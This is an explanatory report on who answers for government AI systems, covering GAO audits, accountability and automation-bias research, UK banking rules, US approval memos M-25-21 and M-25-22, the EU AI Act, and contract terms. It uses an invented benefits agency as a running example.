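| Suspension | No separate role | Who may stop or limit the system | Who decides to deactivate it or restore an earlier version |

The Defense Department has found it easier to write such questions than to keep people working on the answers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, examined the department's responsible-AI work in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). Officials said the department's components had appointed or hired people to lead this work as one of their first completed tasks. Yet GAO recommended that the department define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum where they were supposed to solve problems together.

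That forum, the Responsible AI Working Council, has existed since May 2021. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. By February 2026, the office behind the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

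GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, while three did not know whether anyone would. The respondents' own organisations had chosen them to answer questions about the system. GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the department's total of at least 378, and its findings do not show that any decision went wrong as a result. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

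### Whether accountability changes behaviour

All these schemes assume that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for something. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* summarises 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. The most common finding was that accountable people took longer to decide. This probably means they thought harder, but not necessarily that they decided better.

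In the best-known review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that accountability can reduce errors of judgement, make no difference or make them worse, depending on the conditions. Hall (2015) lists some of the harmful results from the wider literature, including wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping.

The effect of accountability depends largely on the audience. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* describes an experiment on three ways people prepare to justify themselves. If they know what their audience thinks, they tend to adopt that view, which takes little effort. If they do not know, and have not yet taken a position, they try to anticipate objections and so criticise their own reasoning. If they have already taken a position, they put their effort into defending it. One researcher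 told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The forms that help have an audience whom people respect but whose views they do not know, and put no pressure on people to justify what they said or did earlier.

Outside the laboratory, people usually know what their superiors want to hear. *Do the Right Thing* reports on a simulated meeting with staff from advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information.

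These findings bear on the benefits agency's chart. Adler signed the approval, so she has a position to defend, which is a reason to give Bello the power to suspend the system. Nair knows that Adler wants the system to succeed, so if Nair reports only to Adler, she may choose the most flattering of several possible error rates. Sending the same figures to Bello, or to an auditor with no stake in the launch, should make that less tempting. However, nobody has tested this arrangement, and the experiments involved much shorter tasks than months of monitoring.

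Some evidence comes from professionals whose work resembles an agency's. Accountable Governance describes a study in which regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. The regulators who expected to be held accountable gave more thorough judgements by several measures. They recalled the information more accurately and did not give extra weight to what they had read last.

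#### Accountability for work done with a computer

Experiments show that people often rely on automated aids even when the aids are wrong, a tendency that accountability has to overcome. Skitka's *Automation* reports an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that alerted them to events and recommended actions. The students knew that their gauges were always right and that the computer was sometimes wrong. When the computer failed to report 6 of 100 events, students using it missed 2.44 of the six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The computer also gave wrong advice six times, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Even so, students with the computer performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. An agency may therefore have good reason to keep an imperfect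 system, as long as somebody catches its errors.

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on whether accountability could reduce such mistakes. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors with the automated aid than students who were not accountable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who had to identify friends and enemies in simulated combat. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

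The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link among students between feeling accountable and checking.

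This could mean that assigning a duty has no effect unless the organisation also makes people feel accountable. But careful pilots may be more likely both to check their instruments and to feel accountable. The researchers could not separate the two explanations because they found the link only after the experiment and had not assigned the feeling at random.

Kupfer and colleagues ran the experiment closest to an AI-driven decision. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but the researchers had made it overrate two and underrate one for each job. Participants could discover the errors only by clicking through to the applicants' details.

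In *Check the box!*, a control group learned only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

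The warning about errors led people to check more, but the statement about responsibility did not, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Across the experiment, people who checked more also chose more of the suitable applicants. A student who will never meet the applicants has less at stake than a recruiter, so the result may understate the effect of responsibility in a real job. It still suggests that an official who receives a letter of appointment also needs a list of the system's known errors. A warning that "the model often misreads seasonal wages" will probably help Nair more than a paragraph about her legal duties.

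Together, the studies suggest that accountability can reduce over-reliance on a computer, but not dependably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

### The Senior Managers Regime in UK banking

The largest real-world trial of naming individuals comes from finance. In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported that senior bankers had escaped blame after the financial crisis by saying either that they had not known what was happening or that everyone had been party to the decision. The commission called the second excuse the "Murder on the Orient Express defence".

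Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager in advance. Every manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map to show that the statements leave no gaps. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but only if they can prove the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

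The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, evaluated it in December 2020. About 95% of respondents to its survey thought the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the respondents were describing their own industry to their own regulator. The regime also covered all UK banks, so there was no comparable group outside it. New pay rules and memories of the crisis could also have made bankers more careful.

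One enforcement case shows how the regime works when a supplier is involved. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which Sabis, a company in the same banking group, had built and operated. The platform failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed Sabis properly, including checking whether Sabis was ready.

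Michigan's courts never reached such a finding about any individual. Abarca could not argue that the platform was the supplier's responsibility, because his job included supervising the supplier. But his formal responsibility did not prevent the failure, and the penalty came five years later. Enforcement against senior managers has also been rare, so most of the regime's effect, if it has one, must come from managers trying to avoid enforcement.

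The regime is also expensive to run. Banks have to write, check and update the statements, and in 2025 the UK government proposed halving the administrative burden. A benefits agency with one AI system needs to name only four people and four deputies. But a large department with hundreds of systems could put so much effort into updating charts that it has little left for checking decisions.

### The person nearest the failure

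Naming people can also direct blame at the wrong ones. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. In her analogy, the human operator shields the technology and the organisation behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts largely blamed the operators, although a light on their control panel had misled them about the position of a crucial valve.

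*Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) applies the idea to hiring software. A recruiter sees the system's recommendation but not the reasoning behind it, and works to a schedule that leaves little room for disagreement. When the recruiter clicks "approve", the log records a human decision, but not whether the recruiter could realistically have done anything else. Montgomery calls this "agency without authority". It lets an organisation either blame the human or cite the system's autonomy so that nobody is held responsible.

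The benefits agency could easily create a crumple zone of its own. Suppose ten caseworkers each sign 100 of the 1,000 daily decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which gives them four and a half minutes per file. After the vendor's update, each will sign about five wrongful refusals a day, or 25 a week. An investigator who starts with the signatures will find ten caseworkers who seem careless, each with a long list of mistakes, and may never ask about the update.

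The usual reply is that a duty must come with the power to carry it out. A caseworker with four and a half minutes can fairly be held responsible for reading the file and reporting anything odd, but only someone who sees figures for all 5,000 weekly decisions can be held responsible for the error rate. The reasonable-steps test in banking applies the same principle, since it judges managers by what they could have done. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* similarly says that government agencies using AI should consider what information a decision-maker needs about the system's limits, and whether that person will be able to override it.

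This reply is persuasive but harder to put into practice than it sounds. An agency can give Bello the formal power to stop the system and then punish her for the resulting backlog, which makes her and her successor unlikely to use that power. It can also move the crumple zone up one level by choosing a monitoring owner who is senior enough to be blamed but not to get test results from the vendor. If the vendor refuses to disclose when it changes the model, there may be nobody at the agency who knows enough to answer for the system properly. The agency would then have to get the information by contract or do without the product, because naming someone else would not help.

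The people on the chart can partly protect themselves if the agency asks for their written acceptance before launch. Nair could agree to be monitoring owner on condition that she has two analysts, a weekly sample and notice of every model update. If the agency rejects these conditions, she can decline the role, and the approver will know that nobody is yet able to monitor the system. If the agency agrees and later takes the analysts away, her acceptance letter shows who made that decision.

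## Approval: who signs before the system goes live

Ruth Adler, the approver at the invented benefits agency, lets the system go live by signing a risk acceptance. Her signature is a meaningful check only if she has the right documents and could realistically refuse. Memorandum M-25-21, the US federal memo of April 2025 that defines high-impact AI, sets out a procedure for producing those documents. Only high-impact uses have to go through the whole procedure, so how an agency classifies a system largely determines how much checking it gets.

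### The steps before the signature

The Executive Office of the President treats some uses of AI as high-impact unless an agency shows otherwise. These include hiring, lending, detecting fraud against government services, and deciding whether someone stays eligible for a benefit, as the invented agency's system does. An official who believes a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule the official at any time.

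M-25-21 does not apply to software that follows only rules people have defined. A federal system built like Michigan's MiDAS would therefore probably fall outside the procedure, no matter how many people it accused. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers rule-based systems too.

Testing comes next, and M-25-21 requires it to reflect the outcomes the agency expects in real use. Adler's project team could run the system on old renewals for which experienced staff have worked out the right answer. If the system wrongly refuses 2% of cases, a test on only 100 files has a 13% chance of finding no wrongful refusals. A test on 1,000 files should find about 20 at that rate and about 50 at a 5% rate, so Adler could tell the two rates apart.

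The impact assessment must put those results in context by stating the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its costs, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and its expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process. If caseworkers without the system wrongly refuse 3% of renewals, or 150 people a week, and the system would reduce that to 100, Adler has a good reason to approve it. But Adler should also check who those 100 people are, because some groups, such as seasonal workers, can do worse than before even when the average improves.

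Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment and points out concerns or gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file, and the person accepting the risk must receive them when deciding. This stops a project team from keeping bad news to itself. However, that person does not have to answer the comments, and the reviewer may be junior to the official who wants the system. Under the memo that M-25-21 replaced, the Chief AI Officer or an advisory board had to do this review (Langevin 2026, *Who Governs Government AI?*).

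Canada's directive requires departments to consult at least one qualified expert, for instance from a university, and to publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, except for systems with the lowest impact. Systems with the highest impact require two experts. The expert can also be a contractor, who may hope for more work from the department.

M-25-21 has no similar rule for objections from anyone else, such as lawyers, caseworkers or the future monitoring owner. A dated list of objections, with each objector's name and the approver's answer, would have shown which head of Michigan's agency, if any, heard Stephen Geskey's advice against the logic trees. Adler may overrule an objection if she writes down why.

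Signing the risk acceptance is separate from the security authorisation that federal IT systems also need, because a system that is well protected against intruders can still refuse people it should accept.

Adler can attach conditions to her approval. She might approve the system for renewals but not new claims, cap it at 1,000 decisions a day, and require the vendor to announce every update. She can also make her approval expire after 12 months or at the next significant modification. M-25-21 requires a schedule for reassessment but no expiry date. If busy staff miss a review date, the system keeps running, whereas when an approval expires, someone must renew it or stop the system.

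Adler should refuse to sign if any of the following is missing. The list goes beyond the federal minimum.

| What the file should contain | What may happen without it |
|---|---|
| A written classification, with the facts behind it | The system skips checks because of an assumption nobody has tested |
| Error rates from realistic cases, including the number of cases | "Highly accurate" could mean anything |
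| The error rate of the present process | Adler cannot tell whether the system is an improvement |
| The independent reviewer's own comments | The project team's summary leaves out the worst of them |
| Objections and the answers to them | After a failure, nobody can establish who knew what |
| Written acceptances from the monitoring owner, the complaints owner and the holder of suspension authority | The system goes live with nobody ready to watch or stop it |
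| A fallback that staff have tried out | Stopping the system would leave claimants with no decision at all |
| Limits on use and an expiry date | The system spreads to new claims on the strength of an old test |

### How senior the signer should be

M-25-21 tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose officials who answer for the programme's results. There are practical reasons to delegate. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 215 high-impact uses in 2025. If its head had to approve them all within a year, that would be about four a week, and the head would probably read few of the files. An official closer to the work also knows how a wrongful refusal affects a claimant.

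That official also has the most to gain from a launch. The memo does not define "appropriate", so an agency could choose someone who cannot pay for the analysts that monitoring requires, or who would damage their career by blocking a project the minister has already announced.

Canada requires more senior approval for systems likely to cause more harm. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another person named by the head of the department, completes and publishes an *algorithmic impact assessment*, which assigns the system one of four levels. The requirements below come from the 2023 version of the directive.

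| Level | Likely effect of the decisions | Special approval to operate | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | None | The system |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | The deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant | A human |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | A human |

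The Canadian government amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Proposals for that review addressed a weakness in the older text, which named no approver at Levels I and II. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring the responsible official to approve the impact assessment as well as complete it. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended that the assistant deputy minister also sign a report confirming compliance and send it to the Secretariat before launch.

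A Level III system needs a more senior approver than a Level II system, and a human must make every final decision. A department in a hurry therefore has a reason to score its system at Level II, and the level descriptions leave room for argument. For example, losing a benefit for two months may be classed as a short-term impact, even though the effects last longer for a claimant who loses a flat because of it.

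A senior signer has more power to refuse but usually knows less about the system. The invented agency could combine the two approaches by letting Adler sign routine approvals and sending the file to her superior whenever she wants to overrule the independent reviewer.

### Waivers and pilots

Federal agencies can launch a high-impact system without one or more of the safeguards if the Chief AI Officer grants a *waiver*. The officer must first assess the risks of that particular system and find in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision. Every waiver needs a new certification each year, a public summary, and a report to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issued the memo.

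Kupor offers agencies sample wording for requesting a waiver in hiring. The agency names the safeguard it wants to skip, explains why, lists the controls that remain, and says how long the waiver should last. The National Archives is stricter than the memo and allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

The wording of the test for waivers has changed less than Langevin suggests when she calls it more permissive than the earlier one. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) quotes the same two grounds from the March 2024 memo. Of the 20 agency compliance plans FedScoop found, 17 described a process for waivers, and none stated that the agency had approved one.

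Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. Agencies should still let people opt in or out when possible and apply the safeguards where practicable. The exemption makes sense because an agency may learn things from a small trial that it wouldn't learn from a laboratory test. But the memo sets no maximum size or length. If the invented agency ran a pilot on a tenth of its renewals for six months, the system would decide about 13,000 cases and wrongly refuse about 260 people. An approver should therefore set the number of cases and the end date in advance.

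The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, shows how an agency can fail to classify and oversee an AI pilot. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the SBA's inspector general found a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the agency's public list of AI uses. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent and fraud detection is on M-25-21's list. The agency had not yet convened the board meant to govern its use of AI. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

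### What agencies have reported

Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. For 2025, 41 agencies listed 3,611 uses, 69% more than the year before. They classified 445 (12%) as high-impact, 384 of which were at Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent website that reorganises OMB's data, tallied what agencies reported about each safeguard for these 445 uses.

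| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Nothing stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Continuing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Training for operators | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

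The website's figures count entries, almost half of them from Veterans Affairs, so they do not show that seven in ten agencies were silent, as the website says. A blank entry also does not prove that the agency skipped the work. The number of blanks is almost the same for every safeguard, which suggests that agencies left the whole group of questions unanswered for the same set of about 317 systems. If the blanks reflected missing safeguards, the numbers would probably vary more, because an appeal process is harder to set up than a training course.

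Some high-impact systems in the inventory were also not yet live, so their safeguards may not have been due. This explains only part of the missing information, because Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at high-impact uses that agencies had already deployed and found that more than 85% lacked at least some of what was required.

Little can be inferred from a blank field in an agency's AI inventory, as the case of Veterans Affairs shows. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, noticed that the department had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she said that the department might be taking the same care as before without publishing the details, but that she now had less confidence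 in it. Around the April 2026 deadline, the department filled in the missing fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. The inventory doesn't show whether the department had done the work long before or finished it just in time, so an auditor would have to ask for the signed assessments and check their dates.

### Systems ruled not to be high-impact

M-25-21 presumes another 110 of the agencies' AI uses to be high-impact, but the agencies decided they were not. That is about one for every four uses they classified as high-impact. For many of the 110, the agency explained that the AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision.

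Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler thought it made little technical sense, because such systems usually inform a human, and it is hard to say how much of the human's decision rests on them. She thought it much easier to establish whether AI plays any part in the decision. Her test is closer to Canada's and would cover many more systems, including some that hardly affect the result.

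The phrase "principal basis" predates M-25-21. Langevin notes that the 2024 memo also defined AI that affects people's rights as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision. But according to Brookings, agencies then also had to report uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which is a broader test. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight others gained the label. Most classifications therefore stayed the same after the change of administration, and agencies cited the principal-basis test for more than half of the downgrades.

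The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classified just two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact. It excluded a system that processes reports about the safety of children who arrived in the country without a parent. The department has released these children to sponsors, and officials receive hundreds of reports a day, with too few staff to read them promptly. In 2024 the department listed an AI system that would sort the reports and recommend which to read first, and labelled it as affecting safety. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar system under a different name and does not mention prioritizing reports. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that, according to the department, the system only extracts facts from the reports and checks whether they are complete.

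The lower classification is defensible if the department did remove the ranking, but a child's safety may depend on the system if the extracted facts still determine which report an official opens first. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case, because the department did not answer FedScoop's questions. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, complained to FedScoop that such justifications were only two sentences long.

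The rules also make it easier to reclassify a system than to ask for a waiver. The Chief AI Officer must personally decide on a waiver every year, and the waiver lifts only the safeguards it names. Any "appropriate agency official" can find in writing that a system is not high-impact. That finding removes all the minimum safeguards and has no expiry date. This may be one reason agencies reported 110 such findings but hardly any waivers, although many of the findings may be correct.

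### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum safeguards in place or stop using the system. The Biden administration's memo had already set a similar deadline of December 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

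Some agencies could point to results. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs completed its 90 entries and also retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but an approver who saw the agency's own inventory should have refused to sign, because it showed that NASA had not finished the independent review and was still developing its monitoring.

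Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some systems. The Environmental Protection Agency did so for a records management system. The Energy Department did the same for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at one of its laboratories, which looks reasonable if staff use them for ordinary office work. Energy was also one of the few agencies to report a waiver. Its Chief AI Officer waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from past projects, even though the department did not classify the tool as high-impact.

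When FedScoop's article appeared later that month, the Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither answered nor published an updated inventory. Justice and Homeland Security together had 169 of the 445 high-impact uses. One is Mobile Fortify, an app that Homeland Security agents use to photograph people and identify them by their faces. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this did not excuse missing a deadline everyone had known about for a year.

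### The case for light approval

Slow approval also harms people. If the invented agency's caseworkers wrongly refuse 150 people a week and the system would wrongly refuse only 100, a three-week independent review would lead to 150 more wrongful refusals. The review would still be worth the delay if it had more than a one in 13 chance of catching a fault as serious as the one in the vendor's later update, which would harm 1,950 people if nobody noticed it for 13 weeks. The same review would probably not be worthwhile for a system that only sorts office post.

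Federal officials make this case most strongly about hiring. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), reports that the government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, against a target of 80. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Brookings likewise found a culture of risk aversion, in which even talented technologists may avoid experiments unless their superiors support them. M-25-21 tells agencies to keep safeguards proportionate to the risk and, where possible, to streamline approvals for closely related uses.

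Anex-Ries welcomed Kupor's hiring guidance as generally a positive step. But he told Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, that a tool can summarise an applicant and recommend for or against them, which obviously affects who gets the job, and still be exempt from the minimum safeguards. He added that labelling a tool high-impact does not ban its use, as Kupor also says in the memo. They disagree about whether human review of the AI's work makes the other safeguards unnecessary.

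Kupor's answer holds only if the official reads the documents and records an independent conclusion, and the agency checks samples of the AI's output for accuracy. An AI score that nobody can trace back to the applicant's own answers should count as high-impact even if a human certifies it. Meeting all these conditions takes much of the work the agency hoped to avoid, but an agency that doesn't meet them has misclassified its system.

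The conditions may also stop being true after the approver signs. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Kupor's sample wording commits an agency to reconsider its classification if tests or audits show that human review is not working as described. Adler could set a stricter condition under which her approval lapses as soon as the agency has too few caseworkers to read the files.

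## Dividing duties between vendor and deployer by law and contract

Ruth Adler cannot complete her approval file without the vendor, which holds the test records and controls the model. Her colleagues will also depend on the vendor after launch. But claimants will bring their questions to the agency, so it has to arrange access to the vendor's information in advance.

### Owing a duty without holding the evidence

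Suppose a claimant asks an agency why she lost her benefit. The agency made the decision and has to answer, but its records show only that it sent her details to the vendor's server and received a refusal. The vendor knows which version of the model was running and what the cut-off score was, but may not be obliged to tell anyone.

Jankov and Piernot argue that EU law is becoming clearer about which organisation has the legal duty, but that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The law usually places the duty on the organisation that deals with the affected person, because that person can find the organisation and because it chose to use the system, but the evidence stays wherever the software runs. Asking the vendor whether it changed the model may not explain the decision either, since an unchanged model can behave differently when its inputs or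 the rules around it change.

An agency can fairly be held to a duty it cannot meet, because it chose the product and could have refused to buy it without the evidence before signing the contract. If the law excused agencies that knew nothing, they would have a reason to ask vendors for as little evidence as possible. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, Sill (2026) wants enforceable accountability to cover vendors' use of AI as well as an agency's own.

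### Vendor and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for *high-risk* AI between the vendor, which it calls the *provider*, and the deployer. High-risk AI includes most systems for screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding on benefits or visas.

Under Article 16, the provider must design the system to meet the Act's standards for data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. It must also keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and put the product through a conformity assessment before selling it. If the provider later has reason to think that the system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, and to inform deployers where applicable. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and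 notify the authorities.

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

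Two phrases in Article 26 weaken these duties for a deployer that knows little. A deployer has to suspend the system only if it has "reason to consider" that there is a risk, and it may have no such reason if nobody there measures errors. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the vendor hosts the system and keeps the logs, the deployer may have no logs to keep.

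#### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. An agency could become a provider without meaning to if it bought a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters and then used it to rank benefit applications. It would then have to give the authorities technical documentation for a product it did not build.

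The original provider has to help in such cases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, says this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a clause in the chatbot's terms of use could leave the agency with a provider's duties and no help in meeting them. The agency's buyers should check for this clause before anyone tries out a new use.

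The Act also requires a vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. The 2026 amendments added suppliers of AI models to this rule and made breaches punishable by fines. However, the agency is not a party to that agreement. Even if the model's developer told the vendor that a new version misreads seasonal wages, the agency would need a term in its own contract to be sure of hearing about it.

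#### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates for the first two rows below.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
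|---|---|
| For listed uses such as hiring, credit and benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market at the start date, for private deployers | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Already on the market at the start date, for public authorities | After a significant design change, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

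The exemption for older systems covers a whole product line. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Two applicants in 2029 could then be assessed by similar tools but have different legal protection. The exemption spares employers from replacing software that works, but also gives vendors a reason to put off major improvements.

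Until these dates, an EU agency can use Article 26 as a checklist, but it can enforce only the duties set by its contract or by other laws, such as data protection law.

### What the contract should contain

The US government deals with part of this problem through its purchasing rules. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), usually cited as M-25-22, applies to contracts from tenders that federal agencies have issued since 30 September 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. It does not cover common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. Cities and private employers are free to copy its terms.

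The table lists eight terms that the role-holders at the invented agency need. M-25-22 makes only some of them compulsory.

| Contract term | Who relies on it | Failure it prevents | In M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | Nair and Weiss | Nobody can tell which decisions a faulty version affected | Not named |
| Notice of model changes | Nair and Adler | The approval covers a model that is no longer running | Agencies should consider it |
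| Test access | Nair | The agency has only the vendor's own figures | Required |
| Audit rights | Adler | Nobody can check how the vendor arrived at its figures | Partly covered |
| Incident notice | Bello | The agency keeps using a system that has already failed elsewhere | Not named |
| Help with complaints | Weiss | The agency cannot explain a decision to the person it affects | Only through M-25-21's rules on appeals |
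| Right to stop without penalty | Bello | Fees put pressure on her to keep a faulty system running | Not named |
| Data export on exit | Weiss and Bello | Records disappear with the vendor, or leaving costs too much | Covered by required terms against lock-in |

#### Logs, model changes and tests

If Priya Nair, the monitoring owner, discovers the faulty update after 13 weeks, the new model has already made 65,000 decisions. Staff can limit their search to the refusals among those if the logs record the model version; otherwise they may have to search the year's 260,000 decisions. The contract should specify what each log entry contains, including the model version, the instructions and the cut-off score, and should give the agency its own copy of the logs. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for benefit decisions. Michigan's agency, for example, sent Patti Jo Cahoo a questionnaire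 nearly a year after her benefits had ended.

Notice of a model change could prevent most of the harm, provided the agency can keep using the old version while it tests the new one. M-25-22 encourages agencies to require that each new version meet performance standards before release, and that the vendor restore the previous version if the new one does not.

Deciding which changes count is difficult because a vendor may adjust a hosted product every week. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a legal test, the *material-model-change trigger*. If an update in effect amends the rule that an agency applies, the agency would have to go through a new procedure, as it might for a written rule. A contract could use a cruder test. For example, it might require the vendor to give 30 days' notice of any new version and let the agency reject one that changed the result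 in more than 10 of its 1,000 test cases. An update that raised wrongful refusals from 2% to 5% would change about 30 results, so the agency could reject it.

Those test cases must stay secret from the vendor, which could otherwise adjust the product to pass them. M-25-22 requires agencies to use their own data for independent tests, keep it from the vendor and make it as close as possible to real cases. Vendors must allow enough access and time for the tests. The memo suggests testing every three or six months, depending on the programme's needs. If the vendor released its update the day after a quarterly test, the fault could go unnoticed for 13 weeks, so Nair needs notice of changes as well as test access.

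An audit right lets the agency, or someone it appoints, inspect the vendor's records. Under M-25-22, the contract must describe how the vendor tests its product and must not prohibit the agency from sharing the test methods or results internally. The contract could still prohibit the agency from showing them to another agency or a claimant's lawyer.

#### Incidents, complaints and leaving the vendor

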